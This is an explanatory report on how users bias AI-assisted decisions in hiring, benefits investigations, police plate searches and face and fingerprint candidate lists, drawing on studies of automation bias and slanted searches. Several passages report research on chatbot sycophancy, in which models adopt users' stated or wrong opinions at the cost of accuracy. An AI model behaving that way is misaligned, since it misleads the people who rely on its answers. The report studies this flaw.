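# How users introduce bias into AI-assisted decisions, and what safeguards against deference achieve

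## Where a user can bias an AI-assisted decision

Employers, police forces, courts, welfare offices and hospitals use artificial intelligence to help make decisions about people. Often the AI system only supplies a score, a ranking, a possible match, a summary or a recommendation, and a person makes the final decision. This is called decision support. The reviewer is the person who receives the output and can accept or change it, and an override is a decision that departs from the AI's recommendation.

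Efforts to reduce bias in AI have mostly dealt with data and algorithms. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) called these efforts vital but argued that they overlook human and institutional sources of bias. The user is one such source. A recruiter, for example, can ask a sound model a slanted question, misread its answer, accept a wrong answer, or reject a right one.

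### Two meanings of bias

In statistics, bias is systematic error, which consistently pushes results in one direction. A recruiter who always rates candidates too close to the AI's score is biased in this sense. Day-to-day inconsistency in a recruiter's ratings is random error, which also distorts single results but balances out on average.

In law and in everyday speech, bias usually means unequal treatment of groups. Schwartz and colleagues explain that US courts recognise two forms of unlawful discrimination. Disparate treatment is a decision that treats someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact is a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a group with such a trait. As a rough test for disparate impact, US federal hiring guidelines generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of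 adverse impact. If a company selects 20 of 100 male applicants and 12 of 100 female applicants, the ratio is 0.12/0.20 = 0.6, which is below 0.8.

Systematic error does not always disadvantage a particular group. Suppose a recruiter overrates every applicant with a long CV, and men and women submit long CVs equally often. The ratings are consistently too high for these applicants, but neither sex is disadvantaged. Unequal treatment can also occur without a visible gap between groups. Schwartz and colleagues point out that a test can screen out one applicant because of a disability even when disabled applicants as a group score as well as everyone else.

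A model can have its own biases, which may interact with the user's. Von Felten (2025) calls this "compound human-AI bias" in *Beyond Isolation* and notes that the biases may amplify each other or partly cancel out. Starting with a largely sound model makes it easier to see what the user alone contributes.

### One hiring decision in five steps

Suppose a logistics company advertises for a warehouse supervisor and receives 400 applications. A recruiter uses an AI tool that searches the applications and scores each from 0 to 100. The scores predict job performance fairly well, and equally well for men and women, young and old. The decision has five steps: the query, the AI's output, the display, the recruiter's judgment and the recorded outcome.

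A recruiter can introduce bias through the search query. Asking for applicants with no break in employment since leaving school, for example, excludes many parents and carers before the model has scored anyone. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited AI hiring tools, and its *AI in recruitment outcomes report* describes search functions that let recruiters exclude people more directly, by filtering out candidates with certain protected characteristics. A recruiter can also bias a query without meaning to exclude anyone. Someone who believes that former soldiers make the best supervisors searches for former soldiers, finds several good ones, and never learns how the other applicants would have scored.

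At the output stage, a user can mistake the score for the answer to a question that the model does not address. If the tool was built to predict who will stay for a year, a score of 55 is little guide to who can run a night shift. The recruiter may also set a cut-off at 70 and treat applicants on 69 and 71 as meaningfully different, although the model is not precise enough to separate them. Users can also bias a chatbot's answer through the wording of a question. General-purpose AI systems often give answers that reflect a user's stated preferences rather than the facts, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research to which more than 100 experts contributed. A recruiter who asks a chatbot whether an applicant "seems a bit weak" makes agreement more likely. Suppliers are responsible for other faults at this step. Some of the audited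 tools guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names, and the ICO (2024) told the providers to collect accurate information instead.

The screen designer can change the decision without changing any scores. One design lists all 400 applicants alphabetically. Another ranks them and shows the top ten, with the rest behind a button. The applicant in eleventh place may trail the tenth by a fraction of a point, but far fewer recruiters will open that file. NIST's glossary calls this ranking bias, in which people assume the top results are the most relevant and click on them more. Where the designer puts the other evidence matters just as much. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka described scenario studies in which people who saw a computer's advice and conflicting instrument readings on equal terms showed no systematic preference for the computer. The participants were students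 choosing between imagined courses of action, so the finding is only suggestive. Still, it gives designers reason to worry about a screen that shows the score in large type and keeps the CV two clicks away.

At the fourth step, the recruiter judges the applicant. Most people look for human bias here, and the recruiter may follow the tool too readily, too seldom, or only when it suits them. Schwartz and colleagues add the less obvious danger that expert users may unknowingly use a system's apparent objectivity as cover for their own implicit biases. For example, a recruiter who dislikes an applicant may cite her low score as the reason for rejecting her, even though they would have overlooked the same score in someone else.

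Finally, the company records the outcome as "rejected by recruiter". The entry doesn't show whether the recruiter opened the CV or what the recruiter would have decided without the score, so it can make an automated decision look like a human one. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) concluded that many employers with automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions somewhere in the process. Most of these employers believed that their tools only supported decisions, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026).

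The record of decisions can also be used as training data. If the recruiter has been turning down high-scoring older applicants, and the supplier trains the next version of the model on the company's decisions, that version will learn to mark older applicants down, even if the current one is sound. NIST's glossary lists this as feedback loop bias. The company is unlikely to notice, because it only sees how well the people it hires do the job.

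The order of the steps limits what a careful reviewer can achieve. A recruiter who reads every file on the screen fairly still cannot consider an applicant whom the query removed.

### Names for the reviewer's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over available evidence that contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. Even a sound model gets some cases wrong. The table shows what can then happen in the warehouse case, along with four other terms for how reviewers handle advice.

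| Term | Meaning | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Commission error | Acting on the system's wrong advice without checking it, or despite contrary evidence | The tool mistakes a one-day course for a forklift licence, and the recruiter invites the applicant although the CV lists no licence |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the system did not flag it | The tool gives no warning about an expired licence, and the recruiter overlooks the date |
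| Over-reliance | Accepting the AI's output when it is wrong | The recruiter rejects a strong applicant whom the tool has wrongly scored at 35 |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting the AI's output when it is right | The recruiter drops an applicant whom the tool rightly ranked second, on the ground that software cannot judge people |
| Anchoring | Staying too close to the first number or answer one sees | Having seen a score of 62, the recruiter gives the interview 65, and would otherwise have given it 80 |
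| Confirmation bias | Preferring information that fits what one already believes | A recruiter who distrusts career-changers dwells on a short job in the CV and skips the glowing reference |

Some of these terms overlap, and writers use them differently. Over-reliance here means accepting a wrong output, which an observer can count. Automation bias is one explanation for it, but the file may also have contained nothing that contradicted the score, or the recruiter may have weighed the evidence and made a mistake. Deference means adopting the recommendation because the AI made it, without weighing the case oneself, so it produces a correct decision whenever the AI is right.

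Deference is hard to condemn outright. In a simulated flying task that Skitka reported, people with an automated aid did better overall than people without one, but they missed far more of the events that the aid failed to announce. If a hiring tool had the same effect, an employer who looked only at average results would be pleased with it despite the harm to applicants in the missed cases.

A colleague's opinion can anchor a reviewer just as a machine's output can. Confirmation bias can also lead a reviewer to rely on a model too much or too little. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) note that users may over-rely on models that reinforce their beliefs and under-rely on models that could correct them. A recruiter might therefore accept low scores for women without checking them but double-check low scores for men. Each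 decision would look like ordinary use of the tool, but together they would treat women and men unequally.

### From the cockpit to the personnel office

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research of the 1990s. Airlines and regulators had automated flight systems to reduce human error, but Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, suspected that automation was also creating new errors. The term appears in the subtitle of their 1996 paper, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. *Automation Bias*, their 1998 study of airline-style cockpits, traced omission and commission errors to a mental shortcut in which the pilot treats the machine's message as a substitute for looking at the other evidence and thinking it through.

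In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or under-use "disuse", and observed that false alarms commonly cause disuse. They used a third term, "abuse", for designers and managers automating a function without regard for the effect on human performance. In the hiring example too, some of the responsibility lies with whoever designed the screen and set the recruiter's workload.

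Later reviewers connected automation bias with complacency, in which people monitoring a machine become less attentive. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reported that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. Romeo and Conti use the two terms interchangeably but acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether they are distinct.

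Not all findings from the cockpit apply to hiring. A pilot who doubts a warning can often settle the question by checking a gauge, but a recruiter has no equivalent way to check who would make the best warehouse supervisor. Contrary evidence in a personnel file is less conclusive, so a recruiter can explain it away more easily. Schwartz and colleagues made a related criticism that most of the research concerned automated systems that predate the wide use of machine learning.

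NIST's scheme, set out by Schwartz and colleagues, places these errors within a wider account of AI bias that has three categories. Systemic bias comes from the rules and habits of institutions, with or without conscious prejudice. Statistical and computational bias comes from unrepresentative samples and from the way algorithms process them. Human bias consists of systematic errors in thought, among individuals or in groups. Individual errors include anchoring, confirmation bias, automation complacency and selective adherence, which is the habit of following algorithmic advice when it matches one's existing beliefs and stereotypes. Group errors include groupthink. Because the scheme classifies biases by kind, its categories do not correspond exactly to the steps of a decision. Feedback loops, for example, appear among the statistical biases although they start with what users do. The scheme's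 most practical point is that human biases are mostly implicit, and knowing about them does not ensure control over them.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues discuss automation bias under risks to human autonomy, alongside the decline of people's own skills and emotional dependence on chatbots. They narrowed the 2026 edition to emerging risks from general-purpose AI, so it leaves out bias between groups. They find that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has grown since early 2025, and that the strength of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. They also say the evidence on autonomy has major gaps, partly because independent researchers have little access to data on how people use these systems.

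### Decisions that affect rights

A decision is rights-affecting if it has legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Decisions about arrest, bail, jobs, welfare benefits and asylum qualify, but film recommendations do not. This definition is close to the wording of UK data protection law, which applies special provisions to solely automated decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects". The ICO places many automated hiring decisions in that class. Human review takes a decision out of the class only if the reviewer's involvement was meaningful.

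In these decisions, wrongly accepting the AI's output mainly harms someone other than the reviewer. A pilot who follows bad advice shares the danger, but a recruiter who accepts a wrong score loses, at worst, one good candidate out of 400, and will probably never find out. The applicant loses the job and may not know that a score existed. Correcting a wrongful arrest or refusal of asylum later may not undo the harm. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists false legal accusations and deaths among the harms that automation bias has already led to.

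Wrong acceptances can also spread further than wrong overrides. A wrong override usually affects only one reviewer's cases, but a model can repeat the same mistake in every office that uses it. If the reviewers who are meant to catch that mistake all accept it, it affects every case in which the model makes it.

Overriding the tool can also cause harm. If a judge refuses bail that the tool correctly recommended, the defendant goes to jail because of the override.

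## Biased searches: how the question shapes the answer

A user can bias a decision before the AI produces anything. A biased search is a query, or a choice of whom or what to search, that favours the answer the user already expects. The recruiter's search for former soldiers was one example.

### How a search becomes confirmation

Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office suspects that a claimant has undeclared income, and asks the office's AI tool to find "signs of undeclared income" in the claimant's file. The tool is designed to return whatever best matches the request, so it lists three cash deposits and omits a letter in which the claimant's sister says she is repaying a loan. The caseworker now has three pieces of evidence and feels surer.

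Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain that people testing an idea usually look for cases that would occur if it were true, and that this is close to the most efficient method when such cases are rare. The user goes wrong by then treating the results as if the tool had chosen them without knowing what the user suspected.

Some invented numbers show how large the mistake can be. The caseworker starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that a person has undeclared income, or odds of 1 to 9. They assume that the tool finds odd deposits for 90% of people with undeclared income and 20% of honest people. Finding odd deposits should then multiply the odds by 90/20 = 4.5, which raises the probability to 33%. But long files contain many odd payments, and a tool told to look for them might find some for 85% of honest people. Finding them would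 then multiply the odds by only 90/85, and the probability should rise to 10.5%.

Batista and Griffiths prove a starker result for a chatbot that supplies examples to fit whatever the user believes. Let p(h) be the probability that a user gives to hypothesis h. The user states one hypothesis, h\*, with probability p(h\*). The chatbot replies with an example d from p(d | h\*), the range of examples one would expect if h\* were true. The user thinks the example comes from the real world and applies Bayes' rule:

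p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / Σ p(d | h′) p(h′)

Averaged over all the hypotheses a user might state, the chance of seeing example d is Σ p(d | h\*) p(h\*). This equals the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel and the average of p(h | d) is p(h). A population of perfectly rational users would therefore learn nothing on average, but each user who kept receiving examples that fit h\* would grow more certain of h\*.

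Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but a participant might easily start with something narrower, such as "increases by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis and a chatbot, GPT-5.1, gave them new sequences. When the chatbot ran on its normal settings, 5.9% of participants found the rule. When it gave them even numbers from a random list, regardless of their hypothesis, 29.5% did. When it gave them sequences that contradicted their hypothesis, 14.1% did.

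Neutral wording does not guarantee balanced results. Rieger (2024), in *Striving for Responsible Opinion Formation in Web Search on Debated Topics*, compared two Google searches about cow's milk. A search for its benefits returned favorable results, but the top results for the more neutral "should we drink milk" also mostly stressed the benefits. Since people mostly read the top results, many would not see the case against milk.

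### The narrow search effect

The most thorough evidence comes from *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025), which reports 21 studies, 14 of them preregistered, with 9,906 participants in total. The platforms included Google, ChatGPT, Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing and search tools that the researchers built.

In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and then wrote a Google search term to learn more about each. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated the slant of every term. The share of slanted terms ranged from 9% (on crime rates) to 34% (on the economic effects of coronavirus), and these terms tended to favour what the writer already believed. The correlations between belief and slant were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24, where 0 means no relationship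 and 1 a perfect one. When 713 other people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% of them said they had been trying to confirm a belief, so most people who search this way probably do not mean to.

Slanted search terms shifted people's beliefs. The researchers randomly assigned 1,658 people to run one of two opposite Google searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed in the direction of their searches on all six topics. The gap ranged from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. To check whether the wording alone had influenced people, the researchers showed 251 others identical results under different search terms and found no difference in beliefs.

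ChatGPT produced a similar effect. Among 774 people who read answers from its GPT-3.5 version, opposite queries moved beliefs on gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy roughly half a standard deviation apart, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. Biased searches also affected people's choices. Leung and Urminsky had 346 students in the Netherlands search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then pick an energy drink to take home. Of those who searched for benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks.

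The effect is smaller when people write their own queries, since most of those are not slanted. In a study of 751 people, half searched in their own words and half had to use the broad query "caffeine health benefits and risks". A one-point difference in how favourably two people viewed caffeine beforehand shrank to 0.64 points after searches in their own words and to 0.55 points after the broad query. The broad query reduced the influence of earlier beliefs, but most of that influence remained.

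### Correcting the user or broadening the tool

Leung and Urminsky then looked for remedies, starting with whether people would correct themselves if they searched again. Half of the 130 people in the study ran a second search of their own choosing. Their final beliefs stayed as close to their original ones as those of people who searched once. The study was small, but it doesn't support the advice to "search a bit more".

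Asking people to consider the opposite search worked better. The researchers gave 431 people a slanted search and asked half of them, before they ran it, how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite term. This one question cut the gap between the "benefits" and "risks" groups from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale, which left about half of the bias in place.

Changing the tool's results had a larger effect. In four studies, participants typed their own queries into a custom-built search engine or chatbot, which gave some of them broader results without telling them. One version of the search engine alternated results for the person's own term with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". People who saw this mixture rated caffeine at 4.72 on average, against 4.22 for those who saw only results for their own term. In another study, 793 people asked a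 chatbot how age affects mental ability. Half received the most relevant answer, and half received a balanced answer with several perspectives. The second group had more favourable views of ageing afterwards (3.98 against 3.40). In all four studies, people found the broader results as useful and relevant as the narrow ones.

These studies measured whether people changed their beliefs but had no correct answer to compare those beliefs with, so they cannot show whether a balanced answer brought anyone closer to the truth. Leung and Urminsky point out that broadening can expose some users to misinformation, is useless for simple facts such as opening hours, and may not work on people with strong views. The last limit matters for investigators, who may already be convinced of someone's guilt. None of the studies concerned a decision about a particular person.

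An office also can't assume that its supplier has solved the problem. The researchers noticed that AI-assisted Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into a search for the pros and cons of nuclear energy, but it did not do this consistently. They found the narrow search effect again when people used it to look up caffeine.

### Leading questions to chatbots

A chatbot writes its answer, so the user's wording can change what the answer says as well as which sources it draws on. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, and users often invite it without noticing. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) studied real conversations about health and found many leading questions about treatment. People asked whether a certain drug would work for their condition instead of asking which drug would be best.

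AI models are more likely to answer wrongly when the user states a wrong opinion. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put 42,000 factual questions to 14 open models, both alone and with a right or wrong opinion attached. Every model was most accurate when the user suggested the right answer and least accurate when the user suggested a wrong one. The most damaging wording, which presented the mistake as a shared view ("We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?"), cut average accuracy from about 57% to 28%. Claiming to be an expert made little difference. Larger models adopted wrong opinions less often but were no better at recovering from their own errors.

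Users get less sycophantic answers when they ask a question than when they state a view. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested three models on 40 debatable questions and on matching statements, beliefs and convictions. AI graders scored the answers for sycophancy, which included flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults. Sycophancy was close to zero for questions and 24 percentage points higher for the other wordings. It was highest when users said they were convinced. Having a model rewrite the user's statement as a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and it worked best when a separate model did the rewriting.

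It is less clear whether users should sound unsure. Seo and colleagues, like Dubois and colleagues, found that hesitant users swayed models less than confident ones. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, found the reverse in a test of 106 models on everyday choices such as naming a cat or renting a home. Models said yes about 27 points more often to "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" than to the same sentence ending in "right?". This may be partly because "maybe" makes the claim easier to accept. The test also forced models to answer yes or no to questions with no right answer, and most questions in a case file are not like that. Together, the three papers suggest that revealing a preference is risky. When users said they had already settled on an option, 105 of Parikh's 106 models agreed more often, by 24 points on average.

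Newer models give in less often when users openly pressure them. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, tested 38 models in short scenes, such as one in which a user insisted that 5 × 9 = 54. The oldest third gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. An office that buys a current model should expect less sycophancy than the older studies found, but still some.

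The framing of a question still affects the answer when the user supplies the documents, although the effect may be small. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same trial summaries with positive and negative versions of a medical question. Answers to opposite versions reached the same conclusion 72.0% of the time. Two answers to the same positive question agreed only 76.2% of the time, which means that much of the inconsistency did not come from framing. The gap was wider in conversations where the user kept pressing one view, with agreement of 70.7% for opposite versions and 78.4% for the same positive question. In ordinary use, a tool may also select documents that suit the query. The study could not measure that effect because it used the same documents for both versions of each question.

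### Choosing whom to search

A fairly worded query can still produce a biased search if the user runs it on some people more than others. Suppose a town has two groups of 10,000 residents, and 5% of each group are breaking a benefit rule. Investigators pick people at random within each group but check four times as many in group A as in group B. The check catches every rule-breaker but flags 2% of innocent people.

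| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breakers | 500 | 500 |
| People checked | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Rule-breakers found | 200 | 50 |
| Rule-breakers found per 100 checks | 5 | 5 |
| Innocent people checked | 3,800 | 950 |
| Innocent people wrongly flagged | 76 | 19 |

Group A makes up 80% of the rule-breakers caught, although both groups break the rule equally often. Its innocent members also face four times as many false accusations as those in the other group. If the office divides next year's 5,000 checks in proportion to the rule-breakers it caught this year, it will again make 4,000 checks in group A, and the results will seem to justify the same split every year.

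Comparing the number of finds per check reveals the error in this example because the investigators picked people at random within each group, which real investigators rarely do. If they check people in group A on a hunch and people in group B only on strong evidence, they will find more per check in group B even when both groups behave alike. Checking a small random sample from each group gives a fairer comparison.

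Police search logs give some idea of how ethnicity enters such choices. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, obtained audit logs from Flock Safety, whose network links thousands of police licence-plate camera systems. The network prompts officers to enter a reason or case number for each search. Between June 2024 and October 2025, officers at more than 80 agencies made hundreds of searches with "roma" or a slur for Romani people in the reason, often without mentioning a crime.

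Several police departments confirmed the entries to EFF. Sacramento's department said the term reflected an investigative lead. Palos Heights, Illinois, said its roughly two dozen searches concerned a single suspected fraud, and admitted the language was inappropriate. Fairfax County, Virginia, which had more than 150 searches, defended its entries, saying detectives must use the terms already attached to a case.

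Officers entered the terms in the field for reasons, which shows that they recorded ethnicity as a reason to search but does not prove that they chose vehicles because of the drivers' ethnicity. Six searches in Grand Prairie, Texas, come closer to targeting a group, because officers used the slur with a feature that identifies vehicles travelling together. EFF, which wants local governments to end their Flock contracts, also reports that 84% of drivers in Flock-related traffic stops in Oak Park, Illinois, were Black, compared with 19% of residents. That gap is a good reason to investigate, but drivers on the road are not the same population as residents, and the figure does not show how officers chose whom to search.

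### A procedure for the person searching

The caseworker from the beginning of this section might type, "I'm sure this claimant is hiding income. Find the payments that prove it." This query reveals the caseworker's firm belief, requests only evidence that supports it, and assumes that proof exists. The caseworker could take the following steps instead.

| Step | What the caseworker writes |
|---|---|
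| Write the question before the hypothesis | What income did the claimant have from January to June? |
| Run a neutral query | List every payment into the account from January to June, with the date, amount, payer and any explanation in the file. Say where there is no explanation. |
| Query the suspicion | Which documents suggest that any of these payments were undeclared income? |
| Run the opposite query | Which documents suggest that these payments were not income, or that the claimant declared them? |
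| Log the search | All the queries word for word, the results, the tool and its version, the case number, and the fact that led the office to check this person |

Neutral wording has the best support. Leung and Urminsky found that a broad search term reduced the influence of earlier beliefs, and Dubois and colleagues found that questions led to less sycophancy than statements. None of these researchers tested whether it helps to write the question before forming a hypothesis. The reason for doing so is that a caseworker who has already written down a suspicion will find it harder to leave out of the query.

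Running the opposite query has only indirect support. In *Confirmation bias in search*, the psychologist Stafford recommends it after trying it on Google. He got an alarming answer when he asked whether Sheffield was an unsafe city and a reassuring one when he asked whether it was a safe city. Other people who tried the same thing told him their answers did not differ. Leung and Urminsky's participants benefited from thinking about the opposite search, but they did not have to run it. A second search of the user's own choosing had no benefit, so the procedure should specify the second search. Starting a new chat for each query is also sensible, because Yun and colleagues found a larger framing effect in long conversations.

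An office could give the tool a standing instruction to turn statements into questions or to present evidence on both sides, as the researchers did in their experiments. Caseworkers would then not have to remember to do this themselves.

None of these studies tested whether logging reduces bias. Logs did let EFF find the police searches, but as far as it could tell, none of the thousands of departments whose systems were searched had objected. Many entries are also too vague to check. In its *Letter* (2026) to a town council, the Rhode Island branch of the American Civil Liberties Union complains that officers can enter almost any reason and that many logs refer only to "investigations". After EFF's enquiry, a police representative in Irvine, California, suggested using a case number or a different term. A different term would make the log less offensive, and a case number would help an auditor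 find the file, but neither would show why the officer picked that vehicle. A useful log needs a field for the fact that prompted the search, and a supervisor who reads it and compares how often staff search each group.

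## Searching face and fingerprint databases

Police who have a picture of an unidentified suspect can compare it with a database of millions of faces. The software returns a candidate list, which ranks the people who look most like the suspect, and an officer or examiner decides whether one of them is the suspect. Police search fingerprint databases in the same way, and some of the early research on how people read candidate lists was about fingerprints.

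### From a picture to a list of names

Examiners call the picture of the unknown person the probe image. It often comes from a surveillance camera, so the face may be blurred, in shadow or turned away. An officer chooses a frame from the footage, and the officer or the software may resize or enhance it. Both steps affect who appears on the list of possible matches. If brightening a shadow makes the suspect's jaw look wider, for example, the search will favour people with wide jaws.

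The software turns the face into a template, a set of numbers that describes its features, and compares this with the template of every face in the database. Each comparison produces a similarity score, which some systems show as a percentage. Officers can easily misread this score. The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over a false match in Florida, explains that a score of 93% means only that the two templates are close, not that there is a 93% chance that the pictures show the same person. The suspect's brother might get an equally high score.

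The choice of database determines who can come under suspicion. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that UK police search about 19 million mugshots. A mugshot database leaves out offenders the police have never arrested, but it includes innocent people they arrested by mistake. FACES, a Florida system, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including driving licence photographs, so it also covers people who have never had contact with the police.

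Someone must also set the threshold, the lowest score that puts a face on the list. A low threshold produces a long list of mostly innocent people, and a high one is more likely to miss the offender. A list can run to dozens or hundreds of faces, depending on the settings.

### How many candidates are innocent

Suppose the police search a database of a million people, and the software wrongly matches one face in every 100,000 comparisons. That is an impressive error rate, but a million comparisons will still produce about 10 innocent candidates. Suppose also that the offender is in the database half the time, and that the software then finds them 95% of the time. The average search finds 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 offenders, so the share of candidates who are offenders is

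0.475 / (10 + 0.475) ≈ 4.5%

In 1,000 such searches, the police would get the names of 475 offenders and about 10,000 innocent people.

If the ranking is at all accurate, the top candidate is more likely to be the offender than the average candidate on the list. But 52.5% of the lists do not contain the offender, so an officer who always picked the top candidate would choose an innocent person in more than half of all searches, even if the software ranked offenders first whenever the list included them.

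Changing the threshold or the database alters these figures, as the following invented examples show.

| | First example | Stricter threshold | Larger database |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the database | 1 million | 1 million | 10 million |
| False matches | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that the offender is in the database | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of finding an offender who is there | 95% | 80% | 95% |
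| Innocent candidates per search | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Searches that find the offender | 47.5% | 40% | 76% |
| Candidates who are the offender | 4.5% | 29% | 0.8% |

Searching a larger database finds more offenders, but each person on the resulting list is much less likely to be one. A large database also contains closer look-alikes. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint to an innocent man. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, attribute the mistake partly to the remarkable similarity between that fingerprint and his, which investigators could find only because the system searched tens of millions of prints.

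An innocent person's risk of a false match can depend on their race, though the examples assume it is the same for everyone. Wilding and Booth report that, in research for the UK's Home Office, the software British police used had false-positive rates of 5.5% for Black faces, 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for white faces at certain settings. These rates are presumably per search rather than per comparison, so they do not fit directly into the table. But they do mean that, at those settings, an officer should be more doubtful of a match to a Black or Asian person than to a white person.

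### Comparing the candidates

A human examiner is supposed to remove the innocent candidates, but most people are poor at matching unfamiliar faces. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) cites error rates above 10% from earlier research, including a study of passport officers by White and colleagues. Candidate lists are even harder, because the software has already removed everyone who looks obviously different. In 2015, White and colleagues asked people to compare a face with eight candidates that an algorithm had selected, and fewer than 70% of the answers were correct.

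The order of candidates on a list can influence experts. Dror and Wertheim put altered lists into the ordinary work of 23 fingerprint examiners, who did not know they were in a study. Each examiner compared 160 marks with lists of 10 or 20 candidates, for a total of 55,200 comparisons. Most lists did not contain the true match. In the others, the researchers placed it at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom.

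Examiners spent longest on the true match when it came first. Its position had no overall effect on how often they missed it, but those who worked quickly were more likely to miss it when it was lower down. They made only 49 false identifications, 37 of which may have been clerical slips. Most of the 49 involved prints near the top of the list, either because examiners favored that position or because the top prints may have been the best look-alikes. To separate the two explanations, the researchers examined lists that also contained the true match. In those with 20 candidates, examiners made four false identifications, each of a print ranked above the true match, but four errors are suggestive at most. The similarity scores had no detectable effect on the examiners' decisions.

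Howard and colleagues tested a more direct influence, a label giving someone else's verdict. They asked 376 volunteers to judge 12 pairs of similar faces. Some saw no labels. Others saw each pair marked "same person" or "different people", and believed that a computer or another person had made the decision. When the faces belonged to different people, volunteers wrongly matched 25% of the pairs marked "same person", 17% of those marked "different people" and 19% of those without a label. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the "same person" label also led volunteers to accept more true matches (72% against 66%).

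The labels might have distracted people from the faces, or they might have lowered the standard of proof. Signal detection theory can distinguish the two. Let H be the share of true matches that people accept and F the share of false ones, and let z convert each share into a position on a normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first number, d′, measures how well people tell the two kinds of pair apart. The second, c, measures how much similarity they require before calling a pair a match. The value of d′ fell from 1.38 with the "different people" label to 1.24 with the "same person" label, which could be chance, but c fell from 0.27 to 0.05. Volunteers told the pairs apart about as well with either label, but they accepted a weaker resemblance as a match when the label said "same person". It made no difference whether they thought the label came from a computer or a person,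 although more of them distrusted other people's judgement than a computer's. A police search in effect labels every face on its candidate list "possibly the same person".

In a newer experiment, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) studied the details that many police systems show beside each face. For *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, they had 149 members of the public act as examiners in two robbery cases, each with three presumably innocent candidates. They randomly assigned each candidate a confidence score in one case and a biographical detail in the other.

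| Randomly assigned detail | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Confidence score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Confidence score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Past convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time of the crime | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the US Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed participants' ratings of how similar the faces looked but did not change whom they identified. A criminal record affected the ratings less but had a large effect on the identifications. This agrees with a 2006 experiment by Dror and Charlton, described by Stewart and Kukucka, in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

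The experiment does not show that biographical details always bias people more than scores do. The score task used only white faces and the biography task only Black faces, while most participants were white. People find faces of another race harder to compare, which may have made participants easier to bias in the biography task. The participants were also untrained and often inattentive. About a quarter of those who identified someone in the second case chose the man who was in prison at the time of the crime, perhaps because they noticed "prison" and missed the date.

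Even trained facial examiners made errors about 30% of the time in studies that Stewart and Kukucka cite. A 2023 US government audit found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face search had completed formal training. Real lists are also longer than three faces, and Heyer and colleagues found in 2018 that longer lists made identification less accurate.

Most participants identified someone, 74% in the first case and 57% in the second, although they could have answered "none of them". They had no way to find out that they were wrong. A police candidate list has the same weakness, because everyone on it is a possible suspect. The psychologists Wixted and Wells compared this kind of choice to "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer".

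### Why a line-up can repeat the mistake

After an officer settles on a candidate, the next step is often a photo line-up. The witness sees the candidate's picture among "fillers", usually five photographs of people known to be innocent. If the witness chooses a filler, the police know the witness has made a mistake.

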